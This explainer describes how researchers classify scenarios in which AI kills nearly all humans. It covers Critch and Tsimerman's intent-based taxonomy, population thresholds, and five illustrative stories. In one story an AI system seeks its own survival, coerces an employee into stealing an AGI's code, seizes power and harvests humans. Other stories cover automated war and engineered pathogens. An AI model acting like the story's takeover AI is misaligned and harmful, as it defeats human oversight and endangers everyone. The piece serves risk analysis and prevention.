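# Omnicidal futures involving artificial intelligence: how the scenarios are classified and compared

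## What AI omnicide means and why its scenarios are classified

An AI omnicide is an event involving artificial intelligence that kills all or almost all humans. No such event has happened, so writing on the subject describes scenarios for how one could occur. In some scenarios, an AI system attacks people. In others, people use AI as a weapon, or the deaths are unintended. Since the early 2000s, researchers have proposed several ways to classify these scenarios, partly because a safeguard against one kind may do nothing against another. For example, strict screening of synthetic DNA orders would hinder a terrorist with an AI-designed virus but would not prevent an automated war between two states.

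### Omnicide and the terms around it

The word "omnicide" joins the Latin *omni-* ("all") to *-cide* ("killing") and dates from the nuclear age. The Los Angeles Times' 1986 profile *Octogenarian Coined 'Omnicide' During Lifelong Push for Peace* credits it to the American philosopher John Somerville, who objected to the phrase "nuclear war" because all earlier wars had left most of the human race alive. He may have spread the word more than he invented it, since according to the profile he began looking for such a term only a few years before it was published, while Merriam-Webster's *Omnicide* dates the first known use to 1959. Dictionary.com's *omnicide* defines the word as the eradication of all life, including animals and plants, through human activity. In the debate about AI, it has a narrower sense, the killing of all or almost all humans, whether or not anyone intended it.

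*Human extinction* is the state in which no living humans remain, whatever the cause. Extinction and omnicide can each occur without the other. If an engineered plague killed everyone except a few thousand people on remote islands, and their descendants slowly repopulated the Earth, that would be omnicide without extinction. If people stopped having children and the last of them died of old age, humanity would be extinct without anyone having been killed.

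An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify even if it killed no one, while the plague might not, because the islanders recovered. *Disempowerment* means that humans survive but permanently lose meaningful influence over their collective future. Sam Schechner's *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, in Hindustan Times, describes a mild-looking version that some researchers call enfeeblement, in which people gradually cede control to machines until they can no longer direct, or even understand, where they are heading. Many writers count disempowerment as a kind of existential catastrophe, though someone who thinks a comfortable, well-tended humanity has lost little would disagree.

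These distinctions matter when AI researchers exchange estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) pointed out that some researchers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two people who both answer "10%" may therefore be predicting different outcomes.

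The remaining terms describe causes. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not want. The standard example is a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human, that is told to make as many paper clips as possible and eventually turns all matter on Earth into paper clips, including people. *Misuse* means that people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, for example by using a capable model to create a new virus. *Loss of control* means that humans can no longer correct, restrain or stop AI systems.

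Misalignment and loss of control can each occur without the other, though popular accounts tend to conflate them and Schechner explains the second through the first. Engineers who notice a misaligned chatbot can switch it off and retrain it, while a fleet of weapons may carry out its orders exactly even though nobody can call it back. Loss of control also does not have to end in death. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the company's board in September 2026, distinguished loss of control from death in a remark quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. He expects that building superintelligence without more robust alignment would mean losing control of it permanently, but he was less definite about what would follow, saying that most people "could die".

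### The question "But how?"

The best-known public warning is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. The signatories declared in one sentence that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. Company leaders also signed, as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, compared AI with pandemics, which the public had hardly thought about before COVID-19.

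The Center kept the statement short on purpose. It wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously, and a longer text would presumably have given the signatories more to disagree over. As a result, the statement did not explain how extinction would come about. People asked about this so often that Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, wrote a paper to answer them. They first posted *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* in July 2025 and revised it that September.

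A year later the same question reached a far larger public when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Coxon wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" and that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied within minutes that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans. He put the chance of this happening within a decade at over 10%. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

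Sceptics saw the warning as a sales pitch, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public and saying that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. David Sacks, an informal adviser to President Trump, complained that Anthropic stresses the risks in order to saddle smaller competitors with regulation. The marketing theory fits Coxon poorly. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that he had spent three years in research at the two companies but only four months at Anthropic, and that he left two months before any of his stock would have vested. This is evidence that he is sincere, though it has no bearing on whether he is right. Coxon also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but that he feared what the pressure to race would do later.

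In his posts, Coxon listed abilities that he expected AI systems to have soon, such as hacking anything and acquiring real power and resources, but he said little about how those abilities would lead to eight billion deaths. Within days, journalists and academics were suggesting ways it could happen. Schechner and Axios both sorted the danger into two broad groups, humans who turn AI into a weapon and AI systems that escape human control. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, listed five scenarios, from the one he considered vaguest and least probable to the one he considered most precise and most probable. The first is that humans cannot foresee what a superintelligence would do. The others, in order, are the paper-clip machine, a bioweapon that a superintelligent AI makes and releases, a nuclear war that AI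 sets off, and a breakdown of society that AI hastens and humans carry through.

### What a classification adds to a list

Walsh's paper-clip entry describes a motive, his bioweapon and nuclear entries describe a means, and his last entry describes who does the damage. The entries therefore overlap, since a paper-clip machine might well use a virus to clear people out of its way. They also leave a gap. A cult that persuades an AI model to design a plague has no obvious place in the list, because Walsh's bioweapon is the work of a superintelligent AI and his entry on humans concerns social collapse. This is a minor fault in a newspaper commentary, and Walsh mainly wanted to give readers reasons for doubt, for instance that viruses which spread easily tend to be less deadly. Checking that no route to omnicide has been left unguarded would require a stricter classification.

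A classification sorts cases into classes using *dividing questions*, whose answers put a case in one class rather than another. Suppose a household keeps a few hundred books on four shelves: cookery, travel, fiction and everything else. The dividing question is what kind of book each one is. The scheme is *exhaustive*, which means that every possible book fits on at least one shelf. The "everything else" shelf ensures this, but a visitor can learn little from its label about the books on it.

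It is not yet *mutually exclusive*, which would require that no book fit on more than one shelf. A memoir of eating one's way around Sicily, with recipes, fits under both cookery and travel. The household can fix this with a *first-match rule*, which means going through the shelves in a fixed order and using the first one that fits. The memoir then goes under cookery or travel, whichever comes first, so changing the order can move it even though the book is the same. The rule gives each book exactly one place, but somebody has to choose the order of the shelves and justify that choice.

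The choice of dividing question needs a reason too. Sorting the same books by height is exhaustive and exclusive, and it helps a carpenter building shelves, but it doesn't help anyone find a recipe. One can sort AI omnicides by weapon, culprit, speed or the mistake that let them happen, and each choice groups the scenarios differently. The best choice depends on what the classification will be used for.

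Critch and Tsimerman classify scenarios by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who, which gives five classes. They hold that these are exhaustive, and that a first-match rule makes them mutually exclusive. They add that human survival tautologically requires preventing all five. This would be true of any list of ways for everyone to die, even an incomplete one. But if the list is exhaustive, preventing every class on it is also enough to prevent AI omnicide.

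### The purpose and public life of Critch and Tsimerman's paper

Such classifications predate the current alarm about AI. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a list of extinction scenarios and related hazards under four headings (bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers). He put a badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs, which are sudden disasters. Later classifications include a 2023 scheme by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which covers AI harms on the scale of whole societies but does not explicitly consider omnicide.

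Critch and Tsimerman wanted their classification to create *common knowledge*. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. A legislator may privately find an AI omnicide plausible but keep quiet for fear of looking ridiculous, while colleagues who share that opinion keep quiet for the same reason. Critch and Tsimerman think that the subject suffers from this, since raising it can seem "fantastical or aberrant". Large institutions need some public support before they act, so prevention stalls even where most people, asked alone, would favour it. Somerville had described a similar problem forty years earlier, complaining that the mere mention of omnicide had a numbing effect on people.

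The Center for AI Safety had also hoped to create common knowledge, and the two efforts complement each other. The Center's list of signatures is evidence of who is worried, while Critch and Tsimerman describe what there is to worry about. They give one illustrative story for each class, so that a person who raises the subject has a specific example to cite. They offer the stories as possibilities that people can work to avoid. A story can show that a path to omnicide is coherent, but the fact that it is easy to follow is not evidence that it is likely.

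Much of the paper's later publicity came from Tsimerman's career. On 23 July 2026 he received the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, as Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026) reported from Hungary. At a press conference after the award, he announced that he would leave Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI. The Canadian technology site BetaKit mentioned the omnicide paper as background to the move, and Qubit wrote that the paper was meant to make the danger tangible enough for people to develop countermeasures, not to spread panic.

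Tsimerman founded the non-profit Mathematical AI Safety Institute with Critch in September instead of taking the OpenAI job, according to the introduction to Jackson's interview in the Süddeutsche Zeitung, *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* ("I am afraid for our safety"). The first ten million dollars came from the American funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The institute plans to hire dozens of theorists and start its first research semester in January 2027. Hemmadi's *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (2026) broke the news of the launch on the day Coxon resigned.

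Tsimerman is the institute's scientific director. In Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, he said he mostly answers "all of them" when people ask which concerns about AI matter to him, but that his own priority is the science of superintelligence, which means working out what a neural network has learned and how it makes decisions. This is narrower than the range of dangers he and Critch had covered. Such theory could help against a misaligned system, but it would do much less to restrain a government determined to fight.

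The paper contains no remedies. Critch and Tsimerman believe that many exist, but someone, whether one party or many, must hold any power to prevent omnicide, and they leave the political question of who to others. They discuss lesser harms only where a story needs them. They exclude extinction through infertility or falling birth rates because killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent, and they apologise in advance in case this exclusion proves to be a conceptual or moral failing.

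## Deciding which outcomes count

Critch and Tsimerman had to make several decisions before sorting any scenarios, and one was to leave out infertility. Anyone who classifies AI catastrophes must decide how many people have to die, whether dying out gradually counts as well as being killed, whether to include futures with many survivors, and how far ahead to look. People who decide differently can disagree about whether a future belongs on the list even when they agree about everything that happens in it.

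### All humans or almost all

Critch and Tsimerman put no number on "almost all". About 8.3 billion people are alive today, so small differences in the percentage correspond to very different worlds:

| Share killed | Survivors | About as many people as |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 83 million | Germany |
| 99.9% | 8.3 million | New York City |
| 99.99% | 830,000 | San Francisco |
| 99.999% | 83,000 | a crowd in a very large stadium |
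| 99.9999% | 8,300 | a small town |

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and practised forecasters estimated the odds of global disasters. *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers counted humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remained, which means that 99.99994% have died. *Living on the edge*, a modelling study of why the Neanderthals disappeared, uses the same cut-off and treats it as a point of no return.

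Real groups have recovered from much smaller numbers. Hamilton, Walker and Kesler (2014) studied census records from Brazil's indigenous societies, which lost most of their members around the time of contact with outsiders, in *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*. The median low point across 128 of these societies was 108 people, and most surviving groups were growing again within a decade. In the researchers' simulations, a group of two had a 98% chance of dying out within a century, while a group of more than 500 had almost no chance of doing so.

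These results probably make small groups look safer than they are. The censuses cover only societies that survived, but about three quarters of the known societies in Brazil died out after Europeans arrived. Some of the regrowth came from outsiders joining, which the last people on Earth could not rely on. The simulations also left out inbreeding.

Researchers who plan voyages to other stars face the same problem, since a starship cannot recruit new people either. In *Computing the minimal crew* (2018), Marin and Beluffi calculated that 98 people would be enough for a 6,300-year journey if someone reviewed the population every year and controlled who had children with whom. *World ships* (2020) compares their work with that of Smith, an anthropologist who prefers populations in the thousands because he expects a catastrophe sooner or later, and an isolated crew has nowhere to retreat to.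 *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites a similarly high figure for animals, a median of 5,816 adults across 102 vertebrate populations. The low estimates describe what a group can manage with luck or strict planning, while the high ones include a margin for long periods of hardship.

Survivors would need food as well as genetic diversity. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, Luisa Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population, the smallest with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, at between 100 and 1,000 people. Falling below that minimum need not mean extinction, since today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. But Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors,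 because small groups would struggle to grow food and a natural shock could wipe them out.

Having more survivors makes extinction less likely mainly because it spreads the risk across more groups. Rodriguez imagines 8 million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. This assumes that the groups' fates are independent, which is reasonable for droughts. But an AI system hunting for survivors would threaten all the groups at once. Estimates of who could recover therefore apply best to a catastrophe that ends, because an attacker that killed almost everyone might continue until no one was left.

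The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for treating extinction separately from disasters that leave survivors. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. But he thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because survivors of the 99% war could have descendants for as long as the Earth stays habitable, perhaps a billion years.

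At today's population, the deaths of 99% of people would number about 8.2 billion, and the deaths of the last 1% would add 83 million, so Parfit's conclusion rests on the people who would never be born. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that this conclusion follows naturally from totalism, the view that an outcome is as good as the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. The implications are less clear if morality concerns only how things go for particular people, and someone who gives strong priority to preventing suffering may not think extinction is bad at all. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly all of the difference Parfit sees between 99% and 100% of people dying comes from the state of being extinct.

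Parfit seems to have judged other people's intuitions correctly. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 laypeople in Britain and the United States. Participants wanted to prevent human extinction but did not find it uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction that allowed recovery. More of them found extinction uniquely bad when the species was an animal.

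Whether a catastrophe would kill everyone or leave 1% of people alive often makes little difference to preventing it. A safeguard that stops a plague before its release works equally well whether the plague would have left 83 million survivors or none, which is a good reason to count scenarios that kill "almost all" people. Comparing how bad two scenarios are requires more detail, in particular whether the survivors could recover.

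### Killed or died out

Critch and Tsimerman leave out infertility because killing is more abrupt. That is a reason to deal with killing first, but it does not make dying out a different subject. Demographic projections also suggest that dying out could leave less time than one might expect.

Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, projected the human population if all births had stopped in 2024. They repeatedly applied the share of each age group that had survived the previous five years. In their projection, the population falls to 6.5 billion after twenty years and 4.5 billion after forty, and the last people die in 2134. Humanity would lose its chance to recover long before then, since the youngest people alive would turn 45 in 2069 and a new generation after that would depend on technology, such as frozen embryos and some way of bringing them to term.

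In the same study's slower projection, the ratio of young children to adults of childbearing age keeps falling by 7.5% every five years, as it did between 2019 and 2024. Humans then become extinct by 2394. Few trends last 370 years, so the projection is better read as an illustration of how decline compounds than as a forecast.

AI could contribute to extinction through a lack of births, and someone could bring this about on purpose. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, observes that a disease could threaten extinction by causing infertility at extremely high rates as well as by killing. A cult that used an AI system to design a sterilising virus would have much the same aim as one that designed a lethal virus, and screening DNA orders might stop both. Births could also cease without force. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about an AI takeover, many survivors fall in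 love with AI systems whose job is to placate them. If these relationships replaced human ones and nobody had children, the survivors would die out without the AI systems having to attack them.

The distinction between killing and dying out is also blurry. Swanson and Tayman think that without births humanity could die out around 2089, because by then nobody of working age would be left to look after the old. Many people would die early of hunger or neglect, and whoever had stopped the births would be partly responsible for those deaths.

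The word "omnicide" means killing, and using it for childlessness would confuse people. It is better to keep a separate class for induced infertility and ask the same questions about who intended it. If birth rates fall without anyone intending it and without any contribution from AI, the subject belongs to demography.

### Extinction or a wider family of endpoints

Some classifications include futures in which most people survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints: human extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse and permanent human disempowerment. In an irreversible collapse, humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation, though people may survive. Disempowerment counts as permanent only if people have no realistic way of regaining their influence. It can happen to a large, prosperous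 population.

Each of these outcomes can happen without the others happening first. A war could destroy industry and government everywhere while farmers in remote valleys carried on, perhaps governing themselves with no AI system over them. People could hand over decisions to AI systems one after another until they could no longer take them back, while the economy kept working. A fast enough plague could kill everyone while governments still functioned and controlled their AI systems. Extinction also ends human civilisation and human influence, so disempowerment is a separate outcome only where there are survivors.

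Evidence for one outcome may therefore be weak evidence for another. Someone who shows that AI could shut down the world's power grids has shown how it could cause severe disruption. To show that it could cause extinction, they must also explain how people who never depended on those grids would die. A claim of irreversible collapse requires an explanation of why the survivors could never rebuild.

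Estimates for the separate endpoints are also hard to combine. Sienicki and Sienicki write *Q*<sub>bio</sub>, *Q*<sub>civ</sub> and *Q*<sub>agency</sub> for the probabilities of avoiding extinction, collapse and loss of influence, given a hazardous process involving AI, *F*. Avoiding existential catastrophe means avoiding all three. Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if the endpoints are independent, which nobody has shown. If each probability is 0.9, multiplying them gives about 0.73, but the true figure would be 0.9 if the bad outcomes always occurred together and 0.7 if no two ever did. The same three estimates are therefore consistent with a total risk anywhere from 10% to 30%. Surveys can hide this problem by combining endpoints in one question, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) did with extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

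The case for counting more than extinction is that some futures with survivors seem about as bad. Greaves mentions a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world and keeps most people in misery, and a war after which advanced civilisation never returns. Greaves suggests that those who think extinction is enormously bad use it as a benchmark and define an existential catastrophe as any event nearly as bad or worse.

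The drawback is that nobody can observe permanence. As Greaves points out, someone living just after such a takeover could not be certain that it would last. People also disagree about which kinds of influence matter. Deaths are easier to recognise, and almost everyone objects to them, so omnicide is a practical subject for a paper intended to create common knowledge. But focusing on omnicide leaves a bloodless, permanent dictatorship off the list, however bad it is.

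### Time horizons and successors

Humanity will eventually go extinct, if only because the universe will one day be unable to support life, so Greaves counts only premature extinction as a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that a probability of avoiding extinction means little without a stated time period.

Definitions based on deaths also need a time limit. In the forecasting tournament, a "catastrophe" had to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Black Death and the conquests of Genghis Khan each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over decades, so it is unclear whether either would qualify. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of an unintended omnicide, machines take over the farmland and most remaining people starve or die of other side effects within a few years. If the machine economy instead shrank the population by 1% a year, removing 99% of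 humanity would take about 460 years, and a classifier who looked only a century ahead would record a 63% decline.

Greaves argues that human extinction need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if whatever replaces us is also intelligent and sentient. Our successors could include AI systems or genetically enhanced "posthumans". Greaves therefore suggests that an extinction-based definition should refer to Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

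Torres, writing in Salon (2023), distinguishes terminal, final, and normative extinction. Terminal extinction means that our species dies out forever. Final extinction means that it also leaves no successors. Normative extinction means that there are successors, but they lack some attribute or capacity they ought to have. If unfeeling machines inherited the Earth, someone who considers consciousness essential would call that normative extinction.

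The possibility of successors affects which outcomes people will accept. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes "AI successionists", some of whom explicitly oppose the destruction of humans but are open to digital species replacing humanity as we know it. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses opinions including the argument that biological humans are fragile, so machines could carry their legacy beyond Earth even if the humans died. Sienicki and Sienicki assume that extinction would end humanity's prospects, but acknowledge that anyone who lets successors inherit those prospects must define what counts as continuity.

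Whether an event counts as omnicide does not depend on the value of what comes after humanity. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about terrorists, some want to kill everyone so that AI can make a "fresh start". Their attack would be omnicide even if the AI civilisation turned out well, although it might then not be an existential catastrophe on Greaves's definition.

### One future under two definitions

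The middle of Critch and Tsimerman's AI takeover story is a borderline case. Two AI systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots. Less than half of humanity sides with them, a world war follows, and their supporters win. The survivors lead pleasant, entertaining lives under AI rule. The story gives no exact death toll, but we can suppose that 60% of humanity has died and that the remaining 3.3 billion people come to no further harm.

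This future does not count as omnicide, because 60% is not almost all. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's wider definition, it is an existential catastrophe if the survivors have permanently lost any realistic way to regain control, even if the takeover had killed nobody. In the original story, the AI systems later build an economy that needs no people and then harvest the remaining humans for materials. A classifier would therefore record disempowerment if they assessed the outcome just after the war, but omnicide if they assessed it a little later.

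## Sorting scenarios by who intended to kill

Once a future counts as omnicide, Critch and Tsimerman classify it by intent alone. The weapon, the speed and the exact death toll don't affect the classification.

### The decision tree

To apply the scheme, a classifier goes through these questions in order and stops as soon as one of them settles the matter:

1. Did an intent to kill lie behind the deaths? If not, the omnicide is unintentional.
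2. Did a state hold that intent? If so, it is an omnicide by a state.
3. Did another institution, such as a company, hold it? If so, it is an omnicide by an institution.
4. Did individuals hold it? If so, it is an omnicide by individuals.
5. If no humans held it, an AI system must have, and it is an omnicide by AI.

Every AI omnicide fits somewhere on this list, because either no one intended to kill, or humans did, or only AI systems did. Humans who intend to kill act for a state, for another institution, or for neither, in which case they count as individuals. Walsh's list had no obvious place for a cult that gets an AI model to design a plague. On this list, the cult goes under individuals if it is small and under institutions if it is large. The border between those two categories is vague, but the cult fits into one or the other.

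The scheme is exhaustive partly because the unintentional class includes every scenario that fits no other class. It would include an economy that starves people, a virus that leaks from an AI-run laboratory, and any accident nobody has thought of yet. These have little in common, so classifying a scenario as unintentional is little help in working out how to prevent it.

Several parties can intend to kill at once. Suppose a government orders an AI system to wipe out a rival population, and the AI system also intends to kill those people for its own reasons. Under the first-match rule, this is an omnicide by a state because states come before AI on the list. The unintentional class comes first, but its position doesn't affect how cases are classified, because a case with no intent to kill can't fit any other class.

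Critch and Tsimerman do not explain why they chose this order. It has the advantage that people who meant to kill cannot shift the blame to their machines. The drawback is that the AI class contains only cases in which no human intended the deaths. Anyone using it to count how often AI systems try to kill people would miss every scenario in which the systems had human partners. Critch's earlier scheme with Russell, *TASRA* (2023), sorts by accountability instead.

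The remaining rule, *transferred intent*, comes from criminal law, where an intent to kill one victim also covers others who die as a result. If a man tries to shoot his neighbour dead but the bullet kills a passer-by, a court can convict him of murder. Critch and Tsimerman likewise classify an omnicide as intentional if someone plans to kill some people and ends up killing nearly everyone.

In Critch and Tsimerman's classification, a scenario can count as intentional even if nobody meant to kill all of humanity, but someone must have intended to kill somebody. A war between two countries that escalated out of control can therefore count as intentional even if neither government wanted humanity to die out. People who foresee deaths and accept them as a consequence of pursuing something else do not intend them in this sense, although the distinction can be hard to make.

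The five stories give one example of each class. Critch and Tsimerman do not say when anyone could have stopped the events, but each story suggests at least one point.

### An automated economy abandons farming

In one scenario, companies let language models handle their correspondence, and humanoid robots become cheap enough for middle-class households. The robots are good listeners, so many people befriend them, and more and more jurisdictions grant them legal rights. Politicians come close to promising that they will follow their AI advisers' recommendations, and some countries later let AI systems run for office. Robots form unions, take paid work and outperform people at almost every job. They become the main producers, the main consumers and a majority of the electorate. Covering farmland with solar panels pays better than growing food, so one region after another stops farming. In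 some places, pollution that is harmless to machines poisons people. Some humans revolt, and the machines kill them as pests. Famine and other side effects kill most of the rest.

This omnicide is unintentional because nobody converts the farmland in order to kill humans, though many people accept that humans will die as a result. The machines kill the rebels on purpose, but the omnicide still counts as unintentional because those killings do not cause the famine.

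Critch (2024) calls this kind of process "industrial dehumanization" in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He proposes that humanity permanently protect the industries that serve people and not machines, such as agriculture, healthcare and education. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of the essay, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, asked how people could keep such protections without any economic, political or military power to enforce them. Critch answered that they couldn't, and that humans must keep some power over machines to avoid extinction. If he is right, people in the story would have to act before robots outnumber human voters, because by the time the farms close they can only protest.

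Making AI systems obedient would not be enough to prevent human extinction, because some of their owners might not mind it. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch estimates that between 1% and 10% of AI developers feel all right about causing human extinction to achieve other goals. Some of the people he describes are indifferent, and others think humanity deserves to be punished. If people who wanted to punish humanity steered the economy away from farming to starve everyone, the same famine would be classified as an omnicide by individuals.

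### Automated red lines start a world war

Robots make it cheaper for countries to mine, manufacture and farm at home, and solar power reduces their need for imported fuel. As they trade less, each country has less to lose from a war and assumes the same is true of its rivals, so they all arm. Governments replace soldiers with drones, which they present as a way to save lives, and then give AI systems command because humans cannot coordinate tens of millions of drones at once. During negotiations, leaders show toughness by programming red lines into the fleets. If a rival crosses one, the drones attack immediately. These responses are too aggressive, so a counterattack crosses another red line and triggers a further response. Leaders who want to stop this face technical difficulties and look weak to their own people. The fighting grows into a global war in which the machines keep fighting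 even as the populations they serve die out.

The story belongs to the state class because governments program the attacks. This classification relies heavily on transferred intent. No leader in the story decides to kill civilians, let alone everyone, so the classification assumes that the red lines authorise killing enemy soldiers or citizens and not just shooting down drones.

Leaders have the best chance to prevent the war when they choose what to automate. If rival governments agreed that a human must approve every counterattack, their leaders would have time to call each other after a border incident. But each government would worry that the other was cheating, since the side with faster drones might win. Once the cascade of counterattacks has begun, stopping it depends on leaders being willing to look weak.

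### Robotics companies fight governments

AI companies automate most of their research, including the design of robots, and come to own fleets that can mine, manufacture and build more robots. This alarms governments, but legislatures split along party lines and pass no laws. Employees become more loyal to their companies than to their countries, and those who disagree resign, leaving a more hostile workforce. Spy drones from an authoritarian country then approach a company's site. The company destroys them and strikes back abroad without permission. Its own government sends in the police, so the executives secretly launch a cyberattack on that government as a distraction. The government finds out and uses military force, and companies in other countries begin fighting their governments too. Meanwhile, one company has secretly made a lethal pathogen and a vaccine for its staff. When a government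 attacks another company, the company with the pathogen releases it and tries to use the vaccine to bargain for its employees' safety. This fails, and most people die within months.

This story belongs in the institution class because the company releases the pathogen, intending to keep its staff safe by killing people. Governments also use deadly force, but their attacks only provoke the release. The classification relies less on transferred intent than in the war story, since the company's drones target people everywhere from the start.

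While the companies still depended on the outside economy, legislatures could have prevented the conflict by deciding who may command armed robots. Later safeguards look weaker. The company avoids detection by having its robots build and use their own laboratory equipment, so it might also evade screening of DNA orders.

### A small group rehearses in simulated worlds

In one scenario, AI developers build increasingly accurate simulations of the physical and social world and sell cheap access to the public. Most customers use them for business, research or fun, but some simulate murder, terrorism and torture, and compete on leaderboards for the most shocking act. Talk of destroying humanity becomes common. It is at first excused as a joke, but a growing number mean it. Some want to punish humanity for genocide or environmental damage, and some want to end human suffering. Others want AI to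 have a fresh start, or see killing everyone as the greatest possible display of power. Several groups begin to plot. A plan to kill everyone could normally fail at many points, so the plotters and their AI systems practise in a simulated world until they have dealt with all of them. Then they attack, and most or all humans die in the attacks and the conflicts that follow.

This scenario is an omnicide by individuals because small groups plan it and no state or large institution shares their intent. The AI systems are assistants. Transferred intent is unnecessary, since the plotters want everyone dead.

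The plot is most vulnerable during its rehearsals. A company that sells simulations could look for customers who repeatedly practise the same coordinated attack, much as banks look for money laundering. But it would struggle to distinguish them from the many customers who simulate atrocities for entertainment, and it could do nothing about a group that ran a simulator on its own computers.

### AI systems take power and stop needing people

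Companies begin selling artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this story means AI that is superhuman in all essential economic work. The public is uneasy, and a taboo develops against letting an AGI affect anyone without that person's consent. Companies therefore keep AGIs in closed facilities, where the systems run businesses by instructing human employees. Narrower AI systems operate freely because most people believe they have no goals. Imitating humans has given one of them, which makes content for a social media company, a desire to survive. It gets robots for a publicity stunt and uses one to bribe and intimidate an employee into copying an AGI's source code. The two systems then seize power, win a world war with human help and, once their economy can run without people, harvest the survivors along with other living things.

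The story belongs in the AI class because of the harvest. Humans on both sides of the war intended to kill, but the war left survivors, and no human wanted what happened to them afterwards.

The theft of the source code is the clearest place to stop these events, because it took only one frightened employee with a bag of cash. Requiring several people to approve any copy would have made the theft harder. The taboo did not help, because it restricted AGIs and the danger came from a system everyone regarded as narrow. After the war, people can no longer investigate what the AGIs are doing.

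### What the paper leaves out

Critch and Tsimerman leave remedies to others, partly because most would involve deciding how much liberty people and AI systems should give up for security. They say only that they hope humanity can eliminate all five dangers without severely limiting anyone's rights.

Tsimerman and Critch have each been more specific elsewhere. Tsimerman wants government and international bodies to examine every model before its release, using tests that experts keep updating and debate in public, according to Qubit. He would also like to test models under conditions that prevent certain operations until some other requirement is met, though he admits that this is much easier said than done. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he added that mathematicians could help prove that complex systems of AI agents won't act in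 unintended ways. Critch favours regulation that permits a broad range of AI applications but strictly prohibits fully automated AI research. These measures mainly address the kind of danger in the AI takeover story, and a government that complied with all of them could still program red lines into its drones.

The paper also contains no probabilities, and Critch and Tsimerman do not say why. They may have thought that numbers would distract from the stories, and they may have doubted that anyone could work them out. Axios stated that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. Critch and Tsimerman have since founded an institute that hopes to develop "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for putting numbers on the risks, as Hemmadi reported.

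Critch had already published his own guesses in 2024. He gave humanity about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI, about a 35% chance of going extinct by losing control of one of the first AGIs, and a further 50% chance of going extinct by gradually ceding the Earth to AI.

The two routes can overlap, since an AI system that escaped control might then build an economy without humans. When the reader on LessWrong asked about this, Critch replied that he counts such cases only as loss of control. This first-match rule lets him add 35% and 50% without counting any case twice. But his figures cannot be divided among the five classes. The gradual route, for example, includes deaths from pollution, which would usually be unintentional, and deaths from armed conflict, which would not.

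### The dates in the stories

The stories about the farms, the robotics companies and the AI takeover include illustrative dates between 2025 and 2030, while the other two have none. Critch and Tsimerman describe *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, as an attempt at detailed prediction, but they present their own stories only as possibilities. The stories also contradict one another. In the farming story, humanoid robots are common on city streets from 2027 and later gain legal rights, while in the takeover story a taboo keeps the most capable AI systems from operating robots in public.

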